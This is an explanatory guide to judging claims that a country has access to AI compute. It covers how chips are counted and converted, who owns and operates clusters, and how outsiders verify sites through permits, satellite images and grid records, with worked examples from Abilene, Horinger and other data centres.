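# How to judge a claim that a country has access to AI compute

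## What a claim of access to AI compute says

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Governments treat it as a strategic asset, and ministers, companies and analysts regularly state that a country "has" a certain number of AI chips or "has secured access" to them. These phrases have no agreed meaning. Some speakers count the chips located in the country, and some count the chips its companies own anywhere in the world. Others count a computer that the country's researchers can apply to use, or chips that a company has promised to install but has not yet installed.

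For example, a speaker could defend the invented claim "Country A has access to 100,000 AI chips" in any of those senses. Depending on the sense, Country A's scientists might be able to run a job on all 100,000 chips, a few hundred or none.

### Chips, clusters and units

Training a model (setting its internal numbers by showing it data) and inference (running the finished model to answer requests) both require huge amounts of simple arithmetic, much of which can happen at the same time. An AI chip is a processor that does this arithmetic quickly. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia; Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A cluster is a set of AI chips networked to work on one job. The network matters to the claim about Country A because a hundred thousand chips in one cluster could train a very large model. The same chips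 in two hundred unconnected server rooms could serve many users at once but could not easily share a single training run.

A chip count alone is a poor measure because a new chip may do many times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024) that would have the same peak speed. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, divides the peak number of low-precision operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. By this method, one Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s. If Country A's chips are TPUv7s, 100,000 of them equal about 230,000 H100s. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it is based on specifications, and real jobs can run at quite different speeds.

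Companies that announce data centres often give the size in megawatts rather than chips. To convert megawatts into chips, a reader needs to know whether the figure covers the chips alone or the whole site, which draws roughly twice as much power. The generation of chip matters too. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, reported about 0.2 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates these at 103,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 500 per megawatt in 2023 and 900 in 2025. At those ratios, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need around 200 megawatts with the older mix of equipment and 110 with the newer.

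Chip counts and megawatts describe a machine at one moment, while chip-hours measure what a user gets out of it. One chip-hour is one AI chip available for one hour. South Korea's SK Telecom trained a language model called A.X K1 for about 73 days, on 1,024 Nvidia chips at first and 1,536 later, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of state-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That comes to between 1.8 and 2.7 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips could supply the larger amount in 27 hours, and 876 million chip-hours in a year if no chip ever stopped. Chips and chip-hours are easy to confuse, but a grant of 100,000 chip-hours would cover only one hour of that cluster.

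### Who stands between a chip and its user

Several parties usually separate the chip from the person who runs a job on it:

- The chip owner paid for the hardware. This may be a cloud company, a state fund, or a joint venture that investors set up for one project.
- The building owner holds the site and often the power connection.
- The operator runs the cluster and controls who can log in.
- The tenant rents all or part of the cluster from its owner or operator.
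- The end user runs the jobs, often as a customer of the tenant.

One company can fill several of these roles. SpaceX owns AI data centres, trains its own models in them and rents part of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. Even leading AI companies commonly rent, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so its distribution of chips among companies is very different from one based on who uses them.

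Organizations from different countries can also fill these roles. In the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, in the United Arab Emirates, the lead sponsor is the emirate's Department of Government Enablement, and the American company Oracle operates the cloud. The Emirati group G42 and its unit Core42 provide the underlying infrastructure, and the consultancy Deloitte handles implementation. The cloud uses more than 4,000 chips from the American company Nvidia. CNAS lists the detailed access model as "not specified", so its entry doesn't show who may use the cloud or at what price.

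Country A's cluster could be split among more countries. The chips may be in Country A but belong to investors from Country B, while a company from Country C operates them, a tenant from Country D rents them, and the tenant's customers in Country E run the jobs. All five governments could say, with some truth, that their country has the chips. The law does not settle which of them is right. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 projects, explains that the host state, the operator's home state and the users' state may all claim jurisdiction over one data centre.

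World totals have the same ambiguity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* contains two similar figures. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The first figure counts compute by owner, and the second uses customs records to count it by location. A chip in one of these companies' European data centres adds to the first figure but not the second.

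### Why the difference matters

A finance ministry that pays for compute needs to know what it is buying. CNAS gives the Abu Dhabi project a budget of $3.54 billion. Divided among 4,000 chips, that would be $885,000 each, far above the price of any AI chip, so most of the money must pay for something else or for unlisted capacity. National totals are even less precise. CNAS warns that its investment figures mix announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the underlying documents do not consistently separate them. Price also affects who benefits. A right to buy chip-hours at the market rate is worth little to a university that cannot afford them, and CNAS (2026) cautioned in May that rising chip costs risked pricing out researchers and scientists.

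Export controls on advanced chips depend more on where the chips go and who will own them than on who will use them. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) report in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* that American controls on Nvidia chips caused long delays to Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. But a company can use chips that it never imports. According to Epoch AI, most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China, yet those companies can also rent cloud compute abroad. A count of chips in China would miss that rented compute, and a count for the host country would include it as if local firms could use it.

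It may be unclear who owns the chips. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. According to C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Megaspeed's registration in Singapore is therefore not enough to show that the chips should be counted as Singapore's.

Compute appeals to people who want to regulate AI because the hardware has a physical location. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins describe "compute governance", in which states use their authority over the AI hardware on their territory to govern AI systems. This works best where the host state also has authority over the hardware's operator. If the operator is foreign, the host's police can enter the building, but the people who can suspend an account may be in another jurisdiction.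 Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read such promises as an admission that "sovereign" cloud products leave customers exposed to American law.

### How existing measures define national compute

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states, made an early attempt to define national AI compute capacity. Its report *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) defines the term as all the resources that can support AI development and use towards a country's policy goals. This could include a rented cluster on another continent. The report leaves governments to decide whether compute counts as domestic when a foreign body owns and operates it, or when it is located abroad. It also raises the simplest question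 about access, which is whether the supply that exists in a country differs from the supply that is available. In the OECD's survey, 27% of respondents said they measured their AI compute capacity and 31% said they did not, while 52% reported trouble getting enough of it.

Later OECD work narrowed the question to which chips cloud companies offer in each place. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* summarises a 2023 pilot in which researchers found 187 cloud regions (areas in which a cloud company groups its data centres) across 39 economies. Only 13 OECD countries hosted public cloud chips suitable for training advanced models. The current dataset, OECD's *AI compute*, uses the online catalogues of seven cloud companies to record which chips each location offers. It grades each location by its best chip, so one with a few Nvidia A100s, a model from 2020, ranks the same as one with thousands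 of the latest chips. The OECD acknowledges that the data do not show how many chips each location has. The dataset does not yet cover Oracle, so it omits Abu Dhabi's 4,000 chips.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts a project only if it has a documented government instrument, such as a law, contract or formal agreement, and a material contribution, such as money, land or a dedicated share of compute. A "strategic partnership" that exists only in a press release does not qualify. The hardware must be in the country or, for regional programmes, in the region. The index grades each project as announced, in procurement, in development or operational. Even an operational project may offer little, because the grade requires only that services be "at least partially available". The August 2026 update covers 185 projects outside the United States and China, and more than three-fifths of them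 have a disclosed foreign partner.

These rules suit an index of government effort, but they give odd results as a test of access. Suppose a foreign company builds a 100,000-chip cluster in Country A with its own money, to train its own models. None of those chips would appear in the OECD's data or the CNAS index. If the government added a few million dollars and declared the project vital to national competitiveness, CNAS could list it, even if no local scientist got any time on it. If Country A rented 10,000 chips abroad for its universities, CNAS would leave them out under the hosting rule, even though the universities ran jobs on them every day.

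*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with access, although its subject is regulation and its scoring scheme gives countries no points for having more compute. It separates public supercomputers, private company clusters and commercial cloud regions because each provides a different kind of access. Japan's ABCI 3.0, with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, opened to public use in January 2025, whereas a private cluster of the same size might admit nobody outside the firm. For a public machine, the paper treats the chip count as a description of the hardware and looks to the access rules to learn who can use it. A machine's place in a published ranking doesn't show whether outsiders may log in or whether it suits model training. The paper also says that the presence of data centres, chips and electricity "does not prove practical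 access", because a would-be user may find the price too high, be barred by trade rules or have to wait behind other customers.

### The six parts of a claim

Even a careful list of the compute a country has doesn't show who can take it away. Tran (2026) argues in *Who Can Change Course?* that an inventory of national AI assets in general leaves open who can revise a decision, and that a state can keep full legal authority over a service yet have no practical way to leave its cloud provider. Any test of access therefore has to examine control as well as quantity. Six questions cover most of what such a test needs.

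1. Which national actor? Some particular body uses the chips: a ministry, a state-owned firm, a private company, the country's researchers. What one of them may do tells little about the others.
2. Which cluster? A named site with a known owner and operator is something an outsider can look for. Without a name, two speakers may be counting the same chips.
3. How much? The answer needs a unit, and it needs to separate chips that work today from announced capacity, the number in a press release, plan or agreement.
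4. On what terms? The actor may own the chips, hold a reserved share, pay by the hour or wait in a queue.
5. For how long? A three-month trial and a ten-year lease can involve the same number of chips.
6. Who can stop it? Candidates include the operator, the chip owner, the landlord and any government whose export licence (its permission to send controlled goods to a named foreign recipient) the chips depend on.

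The claim about Country A partly answers the third question and touches on the first. The table compares it with a version, also invented, that answers all six.

| Part | "Country A has access to 100,000 AI chips" | One full version |
|---|---|---|
| National actor | "Country A" | The science ministry, on behalf of the public universities |
| Cluster | None | One site near the capital; a foreign cloud company owns and operates the chips, and a local developer owns the building |
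| How much | 100,000 chips of unknown type and status | 20,000 of the site's 100,000 H100-equivalents, all of them working |
| Terms | "Access" | A reserved share at a fixed price; universities apply to the ministry for chip-hours |
| How long | None | Three years from the opening date |
| Who can stop it | None | The cloud company under the contract, the landlord under the lease, and the foreign government that licensed the chips |

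In this version, the original figure was an accurate count of the chips in Country A. The universities' share is a fifth of those chips, or at most about 175 million chip-hours a year. The same headline could have appeared if the universities had no share, or if the ministry itself held all 100,000 chips.

The parts of the claim also need different evidence. An engineer visiting the site could confirm that the cluster exists and count the chips. A contract sets the ministry's share, its price and its end date. The foreign government's regulations, and any conditions it put on the licence, define its power to intervene.

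## Checking that a cluster exists and is running

Outsiders can test part of a claim about a named site without the owner's help. A large cluster needs land, power and cooling equipment, all of which leave traces in public records or in aerial and satellite images. Because the chips are indoors, analysts estimate a building's power from its cooling equipment and records, then estimate how many chips that much power could run. They usually begin with the owner's announcements, which are free and tend to give a location, and then look for evidence that the owner does not control.

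### Company statements

The owner is often the only source for the type and number of chips, but owners are less reliable on dates. In October 2024 Khazna, an Emirati company that builds data centres, announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and that the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists, compares Khazna's announcements with pictures of the site. An image from the day before the announcement shows disturbed earth inside a new perimeter, so work had started. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but foundation slabs were still being laid in May and June, and part of the frame was still missing in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". Also in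 April, it moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

Words such as "live" can also mislead. On 30 September 2025, the developer Crusoe announced that the first phase of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which consists of two buildings, was live. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts only one of them as running on that date, because trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the other. It counts the second as running from late December. Misreading a chip name can also double the number of chips in a claim. Nvidia's GB200 is a unit that contains two B200 chips, and Epoch AI has found that companies that claim 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 B200s.

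Oracle, which owns the Abilene chips, made more useful statements. In April 2026 it posted that 200 megawatts were operating there, which is the capacity of two buildings. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked finished in a March satellite image, so the post stopped analysts from counting them too early. In September an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 megawatts, to its customer. That matches the 103 megawatts per building that Crusoe had reported earlier. Epoch AI assumes that "delivered" means the chips are installed and ready to use.

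Some owners also publish proof that a machine has run. The Top500, a ranking of supercomputers, uses a timed test on linear equations, so an entry shows that the machine completed at least one large job. The ranking is less useful for AI clusters because entry is voluntary, the test takes machine time away from paying work, and Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022 (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025).

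### Permits and official filings

Most large data centres have backup diesel generators, and in the United States the owner normally needs an air quality permit for them. The permit file lists the number of generators and the capacity of each, and sometimes includes blueprints. Designers often size the generators to carry the whole site at full load, so their total capacity is a rough guide to the site's peak power. Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than that, in which case the total understates peak power.

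A permit covers what an owner may build, but plans can change. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* records that Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025 and that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene. An owner can also build more than the permit allows. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI (now SpaceXAI) had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. The company removed some after residents complained, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

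A completion filing can make a cluster look ready before its servers are running. In September 2026, a local government in Inner Mongolia, China, announced a completion filing for a building on Huawei's Horinger campus. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI treats the filing as the end of structural work and allows three more months for the servers, which puts the start of operation at about 22 December. Rules on publishing permits also vary between local governments, and even more between countries, so an analyst may find no permits for a foreign site.

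### Satellite and thermal images

To tell a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory, Epoch AI looks for the combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, are detailed enough to show when land was cleared and when a roof went up. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images at about 30 centimetres per pixel, and a single recent image can cost several thousand dollars.

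The features vary by company and climate. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside, and in hot places such as the UAE the substation may be indoors. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre does AI work. The amount of cooling offers a hint, because AI chips run hot. At the Horinger campus, two of the three zones have enough cooling for AI, and Epoch AI's timeline covers only the buildings in those two. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that images show little about the number and type of chips or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that cameras cannot see chips, but finds images useful for checking construction and broadly estimating capacity.

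It is harder to tell whether a finished building is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI relied on small clues. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves coloured fringes in the picture. Building 1 had these fringes in June 2025. In March 2026, water vapour was visible above some of Building 1's cooling towers but not above Building 4, where a crane still stood over the roof. By May, Building 4 also had the fringes, and cars were parked in front. The fringes and vapour are evidence that the cooling was on, which is a good sign that some servers were working but a poor guide to how many.

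Thermal cameras can detect the heat that a running cluster gives off. SynMax, which sells infrastructure monitoring, flew drones over two sites in Ashburn, Virginia, in December 2025 and published the results in its *Vulcan Holiday Update* (2025). Two 30-megawatt Microsoft buildings were still under construction more than two weeks after their listed start date, although SynMax's own tracker had marked them as completed. At two Amazon buildings, the drones detected heat from load tests of the backup generators before the data centre was in service.

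The date of a thermal image also needs checking. In the same month SatVu (2025), a British satellite company, released an image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, in which an analyst can tell running chillers and transformers from idle ones. SatVu described the activity as "near-real-time". However, the European Space Agency page *About HotSat-1* gives December 2023 as the end of operations for SatVu's first thermal satellite, and the company did not launch its second until March 2026, so the picture was probably two years old. The site's owner was also a bitcoin miner, and bitcoin machines give off heat just as AI chips do.

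### Grid and substation records

Electricity records can rule out a chip count that is too high for the site. Colossus is a good case because its owner claimed 200,000 chips and the local utility published its own figures. In May 2025 Memphis Light, Gas and Water stated that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts, 8 from an old substation and 142 from a new one, and had requested 150 more. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) has a formula that converts the chip claim into power:

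`Peak power = rated power per chip × number of chips × 1.82 × PUE`

The factor of 1.82 accounts for the power used by the rest of each server, such as its ordinary processors and network equipment. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a site's total power to the power its computing equipment uses, and Pilz and colleagues put it at about 1.10 for AI data centres in 2025. The Colossus chips, Nvidia H100s and H200s, are each rated at 700 watts, so 200,000 of them need 200,000 × 700 × 1.82 × 1.10, or about 280 megawatts. The full 300 megawatts would be enough, but the 150 megawatts the utility was supplying in May would have run only about half the chips unless the gas turbines made up the difference.

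The main weakness of grid records is that a site with its own power plant can use far more electricity than its utility supplies. Abilene, for example, also has gas turbines on site. A substation next to a data centre may serve other customers, and its capacity is only the most it can supply. Epoch AI puts the average power consumption of large AI data centres at 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

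Small clusters are hard to detect from their power use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, estimates that 1,000 H100-equivalents draw about 1 megawatt. Large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses can use about as much, and no power signature visible from outside would distinguish the cluster from them. Utilities would also have to share their records.

### From cooling equipment to a chip count

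Epoch AI combines all this evidence in its database of AI data centres. Its analysts find a site through news, company announcements or images of the surrounding area, and then collect permits, disclosures and pictures taken over several months or years. From these they calculate capacity in stages:

1. Identify the type of cooling and count the units. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gives the capacity of each unit from the number and size of its fans and the floor space it takes up.
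2. Convert cooling into IT power, the power that the servers and network equipment draw at full load:
   `IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead`
3. Establish the chip type from a company disclosure, or infer it from the chips the owner was acquiring a quarter earlier.
4. Convert power into chips:
   `Chip count = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)`
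5. Convert the chips into H100-equivalents, taking the H100's peak speed as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second.

For example, one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 megawatts by standard industry conversions, close to the model's estimate. The cooling also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so the capacity is divided by an overhead factor to estimate IT power. This factor lies between 1 and the ratio of the site's peak power to its IT power, which Epoch AI normally sets at 1.2 for companies such as Google and 1.4 for others. The building's IT power is therefore between 175 and 211 megawatts.

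The Abilene campus is a better example of the later stages because its chips are known. Each building has 103 megawatts of IT power. The B200 chips in its GB200 servers draw up to 1,200 watts each, and multiplying by 1.74 for the two overheads gives 2,088 watts per chip. At that rate, a building can power about 49,300 chips, close to the 50,000 that Epoch AI uses. Each B200 has about 2.5 times the H100's peak speed, so a building holds roughly 126,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figure is 127,000, or 1.02 million for all eight buildings.

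The result depends heavily on the chip type. The table shows Epoch AI's compute estimate for each of four operational sites, divided by the site's IT power. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers Ulanqab, a Chinese campus. The Omaha figures are for the whole site and come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*.

| Site | Estimated chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
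| Abilene, United States | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Omaha, United States | Google TPUs, four versions | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Ulanqab, China | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Horinger, China | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

A megawatt at Abilene supports about two and a half times as much compute as a megawatt at Horinger. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI multiplies Horinger's chip capacity by a reported occupancy rate of about 76% to account for empty racks. Even so, an analyst who measured a foreign building's power perfectly but guessed the wrong chip could misestimate its compute by a factor of two.

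### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its IT power estimates will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it estimates 100 megawatts, the real figure is probably between about 71 and 140. Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be half or twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. But the model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI knew the true capacity. In other cases, its predictions were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate from a known chip count. However, Epoch AI used reference data to tune the model, so its errors on new buildings may be larger.

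Epoch AI prefers to have several sources for each site. It has six estimates of the power of each Abilene building, some from direct reports and others from its own cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts of total facility power, and Epoch AI settled on 147. That figure is higher than the 103 megawatts of IT power because it includes cooling and other losses.

At the Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which need a different model. It caught the error because the resulting estimate, 1.5 gigawatts, was unrealistic for a building of that size. If the same mistake had only doubled the figure for a little-known site with no permits, it might have gone unnoticed.

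Dates are also uncertain, because some entries put observations and forecasts under the same label. Epoch AI lists Abilene as operational with 1,019,000 H100-equivalents as of 1 November 2026. Oracle's September statement covers six buildings, which hold 764,000 of these. The other 255,000 are in Buildings 7 and 8, which had roofs but were still being fitted out in late July. Epoch AI estimated their start date from the pace of an earlier building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists a start date of 1 December 2026 for the first two buildings, but the latest high-resolution image is from November 2025. When Epoch AI updated the page on 23 November 2026, the site's current compute was zero. Anyone who quotes such a figure should also give the date of the last direct evidence.

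### What "Existing" means in a list of clusters

Epoch AI also keeps a database of more than 500 GPU clusters, which relies mainly on news articles, press releases, research papers and published lists of supercomputers. The status "Existing" means that Epoch AI believes the cluster is operational, with over 80% of its chips available for training. A separate "Certainty" rating shows how likely the cluster is to exist, now or in the future, roughly as described. A planned cluster can therefore have a high certainty rating, and an existing cluster can have a low one if Epoch AI had to guess its chip type from its power.

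Suppose the database lists Country A's cluster as existing, with 100,000 chips. Nearly 20,000 of them could be out of service without changing the label, on top of any other losses between installed and usable chips. The entry describes the cluster at one point in time, usually when it first opened. Epoch AI adds a new entry only if performance grows by more than 20% or the owner replaces most of the chips. The listed opening date is often a few months late because, by default, it is the first date on which Epoch AI had confirmation that a job could run on at least 80% of the cluster.

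Adding up every row in the database would overstate what exists. When Pilz and colleagues analysed an early version in 2025, they kept 470 of its 825 entries. They removed 113 planned systems, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be a single cluster and 15 that were too uncertain. Most of the other 99 were too small.

### What the databases leave out

Epoch AI estimates that its data centre database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. In September, when the database had 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44%; it now has 99 sites. The GPU clusters database covered only 10–20% of the world's total as of early 2025, and its coverage was uneven, with an estimated 43% of Meta's chips and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues still consider the shares of different countries broadly representative, partly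 because they found similar coverage for the United States and China. A country's total in either database is best read as the part of its compute that analysts have found.

Some of the gaps exist because the data centre project tends to miss sites below 100 megawatts, and many public research machines are far smaller. By the formula above, Japan's ABCI 3.0, which has 6,128 H200s, needs about 9 megawatts. Satellite analysis is of little use for a machine that small, but a public owner has more reason to publish the details.

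Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese systems in its clusters database and rounds their numbers to one significant figure, so an entry of 10,000 chips could stand for anything from 9,500 to almost 15,000. It did this after reports that attention from American think tanks had made Chinese sources less open, and it may give trusted researchers the full data on request. Pilz and colleagues report that some Chinese web pages cited in earlier public reports later disappeared or turned into malware. The data centre database does name Chinese sites, including Horinger and Ulanqab.

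Except for an inspection under a treaty, none of these methods lets an outsider see the chips in person, and even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses them. Epoch AI acknowledges this and explains that AI companies often keep their rental deals secret. Its Omaha entry lists Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user of Google's own chips. Ownership is also uncertain at Ulanqab, where the chips are "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the Chinese company behind TikTok. The clusters database has a column for users, but it often repeats the owner's name.

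## From announced capacity to usable capacity

A cluster's usable capacity is the number of chips that are installed, powered and working, so that a job could run on them today. It can take years to reach the announced capacity. Suppose Country A announced a cluster of 100,000 chips two years ago. Workers have since installed 60,000 of them, 45,000 have electricity, and 90% of those work, which leaves 40,500 usable chips. A minister could accurately report 100,000 chips announced, the chip supplier 60,000 installed, and the site's engineers 40,500 usable.

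### The stages of delivery

A new cluster goes through roughly nine stages between the press release and its first outside user. At each stage somebody signs or files a document, which is usually better evidence than the announcement because its author could lose money or face a legal dispute over a false entry.

| Stage | Document that proves it | Usual cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Signed contract | The agreement, or a prospectus or stock exchange filing that describes it | The customer or the lender will not commit |
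| Land | Registered title or lease | The seller or an existing occupier still holds the site |
| Planning consent | The planning authority's decision notice, with its conditions | Objections, design changes, court challenges |
| Grid connection | An accepted connection offer with a date and a number of megawatts | A queue for capacity, or a substation that does not exist yet |
| Building | Completion certificate | Shortages of labour, transformers or cooling equipment |
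| Chip delivery | Delivery records with serial numbers, customs entries | Chip shortages, export licences |
| Power-on | Commissioning report, meter readings | Late substation work, faults in the cooling |
| Acceptance test | Certificate signed by the customer | Faulty chips or network links |
| Service | Invoices, or logs of users' jobs | Unfinished software, no agreed terms for users |

Developers work on several stages at once, and not always in this order. A project can't open until every stage is finished, so one with eight of the nine documents may still be years from running a job.

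Companies sometimes publicise a customer before there is a contract. A campus at Narvik, in Arctic Norway, was marketed as part of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been in talks for capacity there but had not reached an agreement with Nscale, a London company that builds data centres and rents out AI chips. Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 chips at the campus instead. The change of customer removed these chips from OpenAI's total but did not alter Norway's.

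A signed contract is only a promise of future chips. A company counts the full value of a compute deal as contracted revenue on the day it is signed, which can be years before any chip is switched on, as The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* explains. For example, Nscale had 50,000 active chips out of about 461,000 active or under contract (11%), according to *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей*, a Russian-language ServerNews report on the prospectus for Nscale's planned share sale. By value, active contracts made up $6.4 billion of $105.8 billion (6%). The number of active chips had doubled from the 25,000 listed in the previous prospectus, dated 31 August 2026. But Nscale had not yet signed the financing for a $45 billion deal with Anthropic, which may be able to cancel if Nscale delivers late.

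In England, "approved" can refer to several points in the planning process. Tritax Big Box, a property company, published *Planning consent secured for 107MW data centre* in July 2026, after a six-week judicial review of its Slough site had ended. In August a committee of Hounslow Council, in west London, voted for a data centre, but Bicer (2026) notes in *West London data center approved despite power, water concerns* that the scheme still had to go to the Mayor of London. A developer may also hold only outline permission, which approves the development in principle but leaves details such as the building's appearance for later approval. Even after those details are approved, the developer may have to satisfy conditions on matters such as drainage or archaeology.

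### The wait for electricity

The grid connection is often the slowest stage in Britain. In October 2026, 315 data centre projects with a combined demand of 73 gigawatts were waiting for one, according to Financial Times figures in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's UK Data Centre Exit Puts Spotlight on Power Shortages*. Britain's peak electricity demand is about 45 gigawatts. Developers will not build every project in the queue, and some have nothing to do with AI. Ofgem, the energy regulator, considers many of the applications speculative. It has proposed charging data centre developers between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer, according to ITPro's *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply*. A 50-megawatt project would pay roughly £12 million to £36 million, enough to discourage companies that only want to hold a place in the queue.

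In late 2025 the property firm Savills reported, according to ITPro, that developers had delivered only 850 megawatts of data centre capacity in Europe, the Middle East and Africa since the start of the year. The British queue is about 86 times as large, so a place in it is weak evidence that a cluster will ever run.

An accepted connection offer is much stronger evidence, but the terms matter. UK Power Networks, which owns the local grid in London and south-east England, offers several alternatives to a full connection. Under a "ramped" connection, the supply grows over the years. Under a "flexible" one, the company manages the supply in real time, so the customer may have to use less when the grid is busy. A site with either kind is connected but might not be able to run all its chips at once.

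Some developers try to avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. Occam Edge, a firm that analyses infrastructure risk, tracks 12 projects that will mainly use on-site power, with a total of about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. The cases in Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) suggest that these projects can also be delayed. In July 2026 New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline that was to supply on-site fuel cells for Project Jupiter, a 2.5-gigawatt Oracle campus that is part of Stargate. The decision could contribute to a delay of several years. For such projects, a reader should check the fuel supply and its permits instead of the grid connection.

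### From building to service

A conventional data centre takes 24 to 36 months to build, while factory-made modular units can arrive within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. An operator may therefore open a few modular units early and describe the whole site as live.

Operators often buy chips under a separate contract, which can easily be mistaken for proof of delivery. In March 2026 Nscale had "contracted supply" for 200,000 Nvidia chips, several times the number it was running. When chips arrive, technicians install them in racks, connect the network and switch on the power in sections. The operator then runs the chips and network links under heavy load, often for days, and replaces the parts that fail. If the results meet the agreed standard, the customer signs an acceptance certificate. Rent often starts on that date,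 so both sides have a reason to record it accurately. Heat from a building is weaker evidence that the chips are in service, because it may come from generator tests.

### What is lost after installation

Usable capacity can be worked out from three numbers:

`Usable chips = installed chips × share with power × share of powered chips that work`

For Country A, that is 60,000 × 75% × 90%, or 40,500. The last row of this table adds an invented figure for the number of chips running jobs on an average day.

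| Count | Chips | Where the difference lies |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 100,000 | |
| Installed | 60,000 | 40,000 not yet delivered or not yet in racks |
| Powered | 45,000 | 15,000 in racks without electricity |
| Usable | 40,500 | 4,500 broken or under maintenance |
| In use | 30,000 | 10,500 working, but with no job to run |

In this example, the largest loss after installation comes from chips without power, and the cause usually lies outside the cluster. If each chip and its share of the server and network equipment need about 2.1 kilowatts, as at Abilene, the 15,000 unpowered chips need another 31 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the substation is late, Country A's engineers can't fix the shortage. The chips also lose value while they sit idle, because newer models keep coming out.

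Hardware failures are a smaller but continual loss. Memory, cables, power supplies and the chips themselves all break, and a single fault can disable a whole server, which commonly holds eight chips. The number of failures grows with the size of the cluster. If each of the 40,500 chips failed once in ten years on average, the cluster would have about 11 failures a day, or one every 130 minutes. A customer who rents eight chips would rarely be affected, but a training run that uses the entire cluster may stop each time, because its chips work in step.

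Engineers limit the work lost to failures by saving the state of the run at intervals. If they save every 30 minutes, a failure destroys 15 minutes of work on average. If restarting takes another 10 minutes and a failure happens every 130 minutes, the run loses 25 minutes out of every 130, or 19% of the time. The user then gets about a fifth less work from chips that are still usable in the ordinary sense. Operators also keep working chips in reserve to replace the ones that fail. These spares count as working chips, but customers can't rent them.

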